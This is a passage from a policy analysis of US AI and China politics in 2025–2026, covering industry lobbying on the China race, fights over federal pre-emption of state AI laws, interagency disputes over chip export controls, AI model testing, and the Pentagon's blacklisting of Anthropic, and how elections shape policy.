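|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, and freedom to train on copyrighted work |
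| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy would decide | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China's efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems" | Government testing of powerful models, more energy, and fewer barriers to rapid use of AI |

OpenAI relied on the China argument the most. Its reply mentions the country more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, according to Transformer. Some of the connections are plausible, such as the one between data centers and computing power. Others look convenient, such as the one to copyright. OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits and would have wanted the right to train on copyrighted work even without Chinese competition.

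Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, which could have made Anthropic's own work harder. But it also warned that developers might have to move abroad if the United States did not supply enough energy, and cheap, plentiful electricity would help Anthropic's business.

The companies got much of what they wanted. The final plan called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data center construction and discouraging state AI rules. It is harder to say how much their replies influenced the plan, because they were at least partly telling officials what those officials already believed. In January, before any of the companies replied, Trump had revoked Biden's order and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Google's reply quoted that phrase with approval.

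### What witnesses told the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, divided the testimony into passages of one to six lines, and grouped the passages into recurring themes.

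Industry witnesses mainly argued that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building AI that served American values and interests. Leach calls the last argument "AI nationalism". For example, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senators often made the same arguments. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, contrasted Chinese AI that reinforced Communist Party values with AI that would strengthen open societies.

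China also appeared in the hearings as an example of too much regulation. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of a deepfake detection company, cautioned senators against adopting the kind of rules China had put in place. Someone can believe both that China regulates too heavily and that American rules would let it win, but they should explain why China's rules have not held it back.

Leach's study is better evidence of what people argued than of how much the argument mattered. One researcher chose and coded the passages, and the paper gives representative quotations without counting how often each theme came up. It describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, which does not match its total of 21 witnesses. The hearings also cannot show whether the witnesses persuaded the senators, who may already have held these views.

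By the time of Cruz's hearing in May 2025, both parties accepted that the United States was in an AI race with China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, also said "we want to win against China." But Democrats have often argued that sensible rules would help the United States lead because people would trust its AI more.

### The fight over pre-emption

Since 2025, opponents of AI rules have used this argument mainly against state laws, because the states have passed AI laws and Congress has not. Supporters of federal pre-emption say that a patchwork of state laws would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

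| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI rules, inside a budget bill | Passed the House, but the Senate removed it 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans promote new pre-emption language in Congress | No law |
| December 2025 | Executive order creates a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
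| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law so far |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on some state laws | 203 state lawmakers object |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |
| November 2026 | One sponsor rewrites that clause | Stronger state laws would survive |

The argument's clearest defeat was the Senate vote, because Republicans controlled the chamber and supporters of the ban had warned that America would lose the AI race without it. The vote count exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was certain to fail. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) shows that Republicans returned to the idea within five months, but Congress did not enact it then either.

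Trump's December 2025 executive order used threats to achieve some of what Congress had refused to do by law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right in principle, because overriding a state law normally takes an act of Congress or an agency acting under one. But a state may still avoid passing a law that could bring a federal lawsuit or cost it money.

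Events in Utah and Colorado suggest that the pressure worked in some places. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Butler's group complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's leaders may have had other reasons to rewrite the law, and no court had ruled on the lawsuits.

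Connecticut went the other way. CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, and he signed it anyway.

Supporters of pre-emption in Congress have had to ask for less each time. The ban proposed in 2025 would have lasted ten years. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026 cut this to three, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, was among the state lawmakers who objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

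The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but left them free to protect children and to regulate businesses that use AI. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard, so that states could keep stricter laws. Her changes would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new AI systems, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may not need him, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. The dispute will probably continue after that, because super PACs that favour pre-emption have raised large sums.

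Competition with China has been most effective as an argument against AI rules when a president or a few state leaders could decide the matter, and least effective when every senator had to vote publicly.

### Did American companies invent the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive AI superiority a "dangerous fiction". In a 2026 paper, the basis for much of the Transformer article, he and three co-authors argue that American technology companies and investors did much to create this idea. They give the example of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

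The critics also have funders. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which supports AI safety work. The article discloses this and adds that organisations the foundation funded helped shape the Biden administration's belief in a race to AGI. That admission counts in the article's favour, since it would have been easier to blame only the companies that oppose regulation.

Companies probably did not create the race on their own. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing grew quickly afterward. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. These ambitions were real, though companies may have exaggerated them or confused them with a race to AGI.

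American officials also worried about China outside their speeches. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Officials who speak on background expect their views to be published without their names, so this is weaker evidence than an internal memo would be. Still, it suggests that many of them believed what they said. If so, their warnings were threat emphasis, even if some of the companies that encouraged them engaged in threat inflation.

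The argument also does not always help the technology industry. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, describes how politicians first cited China as a reason to leave companies alone and later as a reason for subsidies, public investment and export controls. The export controls angered Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Supporters of public research money, government safety testing and better security at AI labs have also cited the race with China.

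Officials have even used rivalry with China to defend the competition rules that Facebook wanted to avoid. Biden's 2021 order on competition said the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was to encourage competition from companies of every size rather than tolerate monopolies at home.

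## How do rival agencies and advisers shape policy?

Officials inside the US government also disagree about AI and China, and presidents do not always settle the argument. When they do not, power passes to whoever controls the last step, such as publishing a rule or signing a contract. The table shows three disputes from 2026.

| Dispute | Who wanted what | Who could decide | Result by December 2026 |
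|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting Megaspeed | Treasury, State and the Pentagon wanted to act, and Commerce's leaders wanted to wait | Commerce, unless the president insisted | Commerce listed the company after about a year |
| Testing frontier AI | The National Cyber Director and Treasury wanted more weight on security, and OpenAI wanted Commerce's testers to keep their role | The president, by executive order | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers |
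| Military use of Anthropic's models | The Pentagon wanted no limits set by the company, and Anthropic insisted on two | The Pentagon, subject to the courts | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and two courts reached different results under two laws |

### Why did Megaspeed stay off the Entity List?

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton (2025), an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the purchases looked like another case of chips reaching China through shell companies.

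White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick that autumn to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, which draws on Axios reporting. In May 2026, Lutnick received a memo about the company from Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, heard repeated warnings and told colleagues that the decision was Lutnick's.

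Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* reports that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion at least three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer all argued for action, while Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent, and then said, "Let's get it done." As they left the Oval Office, Lutnick proposed drawing up options, and the others told him that the president had already decided.

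Musk's advice deserves the same scrutiny as Nvidia's. He owns an AI developer that competes with Chinese labs and needs the same chips.

Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, who probably included Lutnick's opponents, and Commerce denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick. But Bessent made the central charge on the record. According to Hindustan Times, he told CNBC on 13 November that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the trade representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen".

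An interagency vote to list a company has no effect until the Commerce Department publishes the listing. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By June 2026 Commerce had still not published the listings. Some of the companies had allegedly supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland, according to Malay Mail (2026). One of Malay Mail's sources said that listing obscure firms matters even more than listing famous ones, because American suppliers may not know what an obscure customer does.

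Commerce added nobody to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* calls this the longest gap in more than a decade.

#### Was Commerce protecting exporters or the trade truce?

The truce with Beijing explains the freeze better than a wish to protect American sellers does. BIS kept punishing Western companies for old violations. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials $252 million, the legal maximum, for shipping chipmaking machines to a listed Chinese company (Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026)). A department that simply wanted to please exporters would be very unlikely to do that. But fining a Californian company is much less likely to offend Beijing than blacklisting another Chinese company.

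The freeze is also consistent with earlier orders from the administration. In July 2025 it told BIS to hold back on new controls while it negotiated with China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Singh's *Tech curbs?*. As part of the October truce, the United States postponed for a year a rule that would have blocked technology shipments to thousands of Chinese companies. Asked later about selling chips to China, Lutnick said Trump and the secretary of state were in charge of the relationship, and "we follow their lead" (Air Freight News). According to Bessent, however, the State Department wanted Megaspeed listed.

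A staff shortage may explain some of the delay. In July 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to Lutnick and Kessler about reports that BIS was no longer issuing licences on time either. Those reports point to a wider breakdown, but it cannot explain why listings that a committee had already approved went unpublished.

Trump defended the delay on 16 November as he left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. He said that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing but that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China".

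An official with no political or commercial stake might well have waited a few weeks. China had already shown that it could hold back rare-earth magnets, and officials had at one point warned that every car plant in the country could close within two or three months, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The trade truce was also due to expire in January.

A year's delay is much harder to justify. Trump was about to meet Xi for the fourth time in just over a year, so waiting until after each summit would have meant waiting almost permanently. If the freeze was a concession to get magnets from China, Trump could have told his cabinet so instead of approving action three times.

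On 23 November Commerce listed Megaspeed and six linked companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which says the listing is a mistake (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Megaspeed probably gained fewer extra chips from the delay than the dispute over it might suggest. Nvidia had put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, months before officials began pressing for a listing, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). An earlier listing would still have stopped other suppliers. The roughly 100 companies that Commerce left off the list may have mattered more than the delay in listing Megaspeed.

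### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Blacklisting Megaspeed would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips that were already in foreign data centers. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not clearly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Renting became even more important after Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200.

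BIS released a rule to close this gap on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It has two main parts:

- **A limit on renting.** Anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data center needs a licence if they know it will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- **A limit on five countries.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. American-owned buyers are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month.

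The limit on renting is low. BIS adds up the "total processing performance" of all the chips, and the threshold is 12 million (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). One Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so a data center would cross the threshold with roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which is less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's Horinger site.

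The rule's exemption in the five countries could help Amazon and Microsoft compete with local cloud companies. But the limit on renting also applies to data centers that American companies run abroad, so those companies could lose Chinese customers.

Commerce's authority to make the rule on remote access to AI chips is uncertain. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law allowing it to control such services. Congress has not passed one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now argues that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. If a court disagrees, the rule will give its supporters less than a law would have.

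In an unusual announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official, said the wording suggested that others had pushed a reluctant Commerce Department to finish the rule (Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división*). Beijing and American exporters could also see from the wording whom to blame.

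Hours after the White House ordered Commerce to act, Trump told reporters that he understood both sides and would "make a decision", so foreign governments could reasonably have been unsure whether he had already decided.

### Who should test frontier AI?

The second dispute was over CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Security officials wanted more control over testing after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at cyberattacks. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave them much of the control they wanted.

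The order sets up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models the system covers, using classified tests of how well they can hack. The director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final choice to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body.

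The order gave the security agencies more influence but no power to block a model's release, because it explicitly does not authorise any requirement to get permission before releasing one (A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).

Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gained the most. Treasury also got to lead a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A week later, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, is public, so the halt may not have been complete.

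There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more about hacking than CAISI does, and publishing exactly what a model can break into could help attackers. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it could benefit from early access to the models that are best at hacking in ways unrelated to public safety. Its tests under the order cover only cyberattacks, while CAISI also looks at dangers such as biological weapons.

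OpenAI urged the administration to protect CAISI. It may have thought CAISI's staff were better qualified, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer them, since security officials might be quicker to ask for a delay.

#### Decisions made without the testers

That same month, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but its findings had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders.

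Kessler told a House committee in July that these temporary controls had not gone through an interagency review because the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). Commerce could therefore restrict an American company's models with a letter, yet it left Megaspeed, a suspected smuggler, off its blacklist for a year after other departments began asking. This difference makes it unlikely that slow procedures were the main obstacle.

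CAISI was in a poor position to defend itself. In April the White House had forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the office has had no permanent head since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español.

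In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce, while a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the office (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. By then the office had been renamed CAISSI because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

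Critics fear that the White House could now soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, and the continuing lack of public reports makes this fear harder to dismiss. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention.

In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy at the White House and of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that this gives an intelligence chief the lead on domestic technology and economics. Clayton could make it easier to use classified evidence in policy. But he now both oversees the agencies that assess how dangerous Chinese AI is and coordinates the government's response to it, so analysts may feel pressure to produce estimates that support the policy.

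### David Sacks and his investments

Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued for fewer rules at home and more chip sales abroad. At the time, he and his firm still held hundreds of AI-related investments, by Issue One's count. In October 2025, he said everyone in the administration wanted to beat China and "the question is over tactics" (Donnan, Sullivan and Ludlow, in *China hawks grow queasy over Trump's push for trade deals with Beijing*).

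By mid-2026 Sacks was an outside adviser but still influential. He warned that overzealous testing of models would slow their release, whichever agency did the testing. He also opposed restrictions on Chinese AI models, which American companies were using more because they were cheap. The administration had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared the proposals would hold back innovation defeated them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

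Sacks said restrictions would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". Those two companies would benefit, but an investor with a large portfolio of AI startups could benefit from the opposite policy, because many startups build products on other companies' models and want those models to be cheap.

His investments are a good reason to want a second opinion, especially on the advice he gave as a government official, which helped decide policies that affected his own companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least as much money at stake, but everyone listening knows that they represent their own interests.

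### The Pentagon's hurry and its quarrel with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy, which said that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that the strategy also merged several overlapping innovation offices.

A sense of urgency helps the Pentagon justify requests for money, skip slow purchasing rules, and resist suppliers who want to set conditions. So far the strategy has brought the department more authority than money, because the budget did not grow to match it.

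There is also a military argument for hurrying. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March, called China the most capable competitor in AI and said AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars. But buying models faster may not be what the armed forces need most. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into a system that people trust in combat. That takes clean data, testing and clear lines of responsibility, which a rushed programme could easily neglect.

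Anthropic was the first company to put frontier AI models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it won a $200 million Pentagon contract. The two sides fell out because Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon would not accept restrictions from a supplier.

In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure it had never used against an American company, and Anthropic sued. The label goes further than cancelling a contract because it can also keep the Pentagon's other suppliers from using Anthropic's models in their military work.

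Two courts have since reached different results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

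The Pentagon reasonably does not want a company whose software it relies on to decide, perhaps in the middle of a war, which lawful missions that software may support. Elected governments are also more accountable for such decisions than AI companies are. Anthropic may gain customers and staff by looking principled, even though the dispute has cost it government business.

But the Pentagon could have dealt with the problem by choosing another supplier. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, called treating companies like Anthropic as supply-chain risks "a strategic gift to Beijing". If the Pentagon cut off a leading American developer mainly to punish it, it took an avoidable risk of making military AI worse. The California ruling partly supports the view that punishment was the motive, while the appeals ruling partly supports the Pentagon's explanation.

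Other departments differed in how they treated Anthropic. In June, Commerce considered Anthropic's models too powerful for foreigners to have. In September, a senior Pentagon official publicly reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist despite comments by Lutnick (Axios, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

### Does an official's job predict their position?

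These disputes are a fair test of the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit" because the departments' usual interests were well known beforehand.

| Department or official | What the slogan predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, on Megaspeed | Caution about blocking trade | As predicted |
| Treasury, on Megaspeed | Caution about upsetting China and the markets | Pressed for the listing |
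| Trade representative, on Megaspeed | Protect the trade talks | Favoured the listing |
| National Cyber Director, on AI testing | More say for security officials | As predicted |
| Commerce, on AI testing | Keep control of its own office | Reportedly invited White House officials to help run it |
| Pentagon, on Anthropic | Resist limits on its freedom to act | As predicted |

The slogan fits about half of these cases. Treasury is the most interesting exception. Finance ministries usually worry about trade and investment, yet Treasury Secretary Bessent pushed harder for controls than almost anyone.

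The slogan could still hold if Treasury's job is described differently, since the department also runs sanctions and the new clearinghouse gave it a larger role in AI security. Personal rivalry is another possible explanation. Lutnick had competed with Bessent to become Treasury secretary after the 2024 election, and the two had struggled for influence ever since, according to Prensa Libre. Or Bessent may have thought it was dangerous for China to have the chips.

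But if the slogan can explain either position after the fact, it predicts very little. Bessent's argument was not entirely consistent either. He said Trump had made clear that China should not get any Nvidia chip better than the A100 (Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*), but Trump had approved sales of the much better H200 almost a year earlier.

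Kessler is a better test because his behaviour changed while he held the same job. In September 2025 he announced that companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms would face the same restrictions, and said BIS was "closing the loopholes". A month later the truce put that rule on hold, and by the end of the year he was avoiding new Chinese listings. His position followed the president's trade policy more closely than it followed the interests of his office.

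This supports Stephen Krasner's objection that blaming the bureaucracy excuses presidents too easily. Trump could have told Lutnick in May to list Megaspeed that week. It seems more likely that he tolerated the delay than that Lutnick, a loyal friend, defied him for six months without his noticing.

### What happens when nobody coordinates?

The NSC's usual job is to collect the departments' views, present options to the president and check that departments carry out the decision. During 2025 Trump reduced the NSC's role and dismissed many of its advisers who favoured a harder line on China. Donnan and colleagues reported that security experts feared nobody was left to challenge officials who wanted closer business ties with Beijing.

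That September the White House also withdrew the nomination of Landon Heid, a China hawk, to the Commerce post that oversees the Entity List, according to Kharon. The White House said his views on China were not the reason, and he returned to the NSC.

Agencies can stall more easily when the coordinator is weak. Normally, someone at the NSC would have asked Commerce why it had not acted within days of Trump's May decision. Instead, other cabinet members had to raise the matter with the president again in August and November.

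Officials who can reach the president directly also have an advantage. On 5 November the deciding conversation included a phone call to Musk, who had no responsibility for export controls. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August lawmakers were already calling the administration's approach to AI "ad-hoc".

Rubio's two jobs make the problem worse. A national security adviser is supposed to mediate impartially among departments, but Rubio also leads the State Department. Lutnick had less reason to treat a memo from Rubio as the president's instruction because it could also be the State Department's opinion.

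The NSC still had some influence in 2026, when it helped write the remote-access rule. A stronger NSC would not necessarily have produced better policy. A hawkish staff could have pushed through restrictions that provoked China to cut off magnets again, and it could not have made Trump choose between a tough policy and a friendly summit. But an NSC that coordinated policy well would have made that choice explicit much earlier.

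### Can rivalry between agencies be useful?

Competing officials have a reason to find each other's mistakes, as the Army and Navy did with the Air Force's missile estimates. In 2026 Bessent's complaint helped turn a private delay at Commerce into something Congress could investigate. In *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded better enforcement, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the handling of Megaspeed.

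Disagreement may also have improved the H200 policy by leading to more conditions on Nvidia's sales. Senior officials argued about safeguards after Trump approved the sales, and BIS's January rule required independent testing of the chips in the United States and checks on Chinese buyers.

However, rivalry between agencies did not quickly correct the Megaspeed delay. Several departments had known about the delay for months, but Bessent spoke publicly only after the Nvidia scandal made the company famous. Officials also leak selectively, so the public mostly heard the version that made Lutnick look worst.

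Competing testers are probably more useful than competing leakers, provided outsiders can compare the testers' findings. Transformer notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. That difference is a reason to ask whether CAISI lacks money, access or skill, and people outside government could see it only because the companies had published the results.

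## What do elections do to policy on AI and China?

Unlike officials at Commerce or the Pentagon, members of Congress have to win elections to keep their jobs, and candidates often gain by sounding tough on China. A president whose party faces an election soon may gain more from calm trade relations with China and a deal to announce. In 2026 the AI industry spent heavily on congressional races, while many voters were angry about the data centers companies were building near their homes.

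### Why do candidates compete to look tough?

The simplest explanation for candidates' hawkish positions on China is that voters dislike China and want harsher policies. *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy* (Jeffrey Friedman, 2022) argues instead that voters look for someone who seems strong because they cannot know which crises a president will face, and that hawkish positions help a candidate seem strong even to people who would not choose those policies.

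In an experiment, Friedman asked people to rate invented presidential candidates, whose positions he drew at random from 52 foreign policy stances. On every issue, participants linked the hawkish stances with strong leadership, though they did not consistently prefer them. He also found in records of the 1960 election that John F. Kennedy's advisers thought promising more defence spending would make him look vigorous and Richard Nixon look complacent, even though fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted the increase.

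Friedman did not test this on AI or chips, but it would explain why a politician might campaign for a chip ban that few voters have heard of.

Attacking an opponent over China also carries little political risk, because few voters will defend China. By late in the 2024 campaign, candidates and their supporters had run 171 advertisements that mentioned the country, according to Goodwin's *As China's power grows, US election candidates are using it*. Republicans bought 82% of such ads in Senate races in 2020 but 36% in 2024, because Democrats had taken up the tactic.

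Some of the ads were misleading. In Michigan, Democrat Elissa Slotkin accused her opponent of helping Chinese companies enter the United States, while Huawei's logo appeared on screen. He had worked for AT&T and Nokia, but fact-checkers found no evidence that he had helped either company make deals with Huawei. Republicans called Slotkin "Shanghai Slotkin" over an agreement she had not signed.

Attack ads about China probably change few election results. The Diplomat's *China Was an Issue in the US Midterms, Especially in Attack Ads* (2022) notes little proof that political ads can tilt an election. The ads may still influence votes in Congress, because a member who fears a "soft on China" ad has much more reason to support chip controls than to oppose them.

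### What explains hostile votes in Congress?

From 1990 to 2001, Congress voted repeatedly on China's normal trade status, and *Did U.S. Politicians Expect the China Shock?* finds that constituents' economic interests played only a moderate part in those votes. After 2003, however, members who voted against China were more likely to come from districts that Chinese imports had hurt, even after controlling for party and ideology, according to *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*.

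The two parties reacted differently to imports from China. *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2021) finds that areas exposed to the imports moved towards the Democrats, who voted for protection more often, until the effect faded after 2010. *The partisan divide in U.S. congressional communications after the China shock* (Kuk, Seligsohn and Zhang, 2022) uses members' press releases to show that Republicans from exposed areas became more hostile to China, while Democrats from similar districts did not. Blaming China let these Republicans explain the lost jobs while still supporting free trade, which their party favoured.

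Donald Trump responded to hostility towards China by imposing tariffs. According to research by David Autor and colleagues, described in Brookings' *How will Biden and Trump tackle trade with China*, the tariffs did not bring the economic gains he had promised, but they raised his share of the vote in places exposed to trade. If so, a policy towards China can win votes even when it doesn't achieve its stated aims.

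Carothers and Sun, in *Why Polarization Won’t Stop Washington’s New Bipartisan Consensus on China*, put more weight on what China did. They examined 638 bills and 3,860 tweets by senators and found that hostility rose sharply in both parties after 2017 and 2018. In those years Americans learned more about the theft of their companies' technology and the mass detentions in Xinjiang. Senators also tweet to campaign, so their tweets are imperfect evidence of what they believed. But the timing supports Carothers and Sun, since many of the factory closures happened a decade earlier.

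Another study suggests that both explanations are partly right. Kong analysed 138 votes on China between 1989 and 2024 and found that the parties have moved together on national security but remain divided on trade. Chip controls are mostly a security issue, so China's conduct probably explains much of the support for them. Fear of losing elections can still push members further than they would otherwise go. Carothers and Sun warn that each party's accusations of weakness may make policy ever tougher.

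### Why might a president prefer a deal?

Before the 2026 midterms, Trump had reason to avoid new tariffs on China, because voters were unhappy about prices and tariffs would have raised them. When Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, 39 days before the election, the two governments extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, to 10 January.

*Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi* (Desrochers, Kine et al., 2026) reports that Trump mainly wanted to avoid disruption. In it, an unnamed trade lobbyist says Beijing knew the White House was very unlikely to impose high tariffs so close to the election. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *China's Leader Xi Seeks to Extend Truce with Trump* (2026), pointed out that Xi could wait because he answers to no electorate.

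The election cannot be the whole explanation, because the truce would have expired a week after the vote and China's hold on rare earths gave Trump a reason to avoid a fight in any year. But weeks of headlines about a returning trade war could have hurt Republicans.

A president can announce a sale immediately, while the harm from a bad concession may take years to appear. After visiting Beijing in May, Trump said Xi would order 200 jets. In September he said farmers would be very happy but gave no details. At the time, China was not on track to buy the $17 billion of farm goods it had promised for the year.

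Fear of how voters will react can also stop a deal. Trump supported a new board to ease investment between the US and China, but trade officials and some at Treasury expected Republicans in Congress and the states to object. Treasury officials privately called the board a "political loser", according to Desrochers and colleagues. The summit did not loosen the chip controls either. Electoral pressure before the midterms seems to have produced a pause more than a general turn towards China.

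The administration became tougher soon after the vote, when it released the remote-access rule and blacklisted Megaspeed. It was more likely responding to the Nvidia scandal, which broke just before election day, than waiting for the election to pass.

### Why do outgoing majorities hurry?

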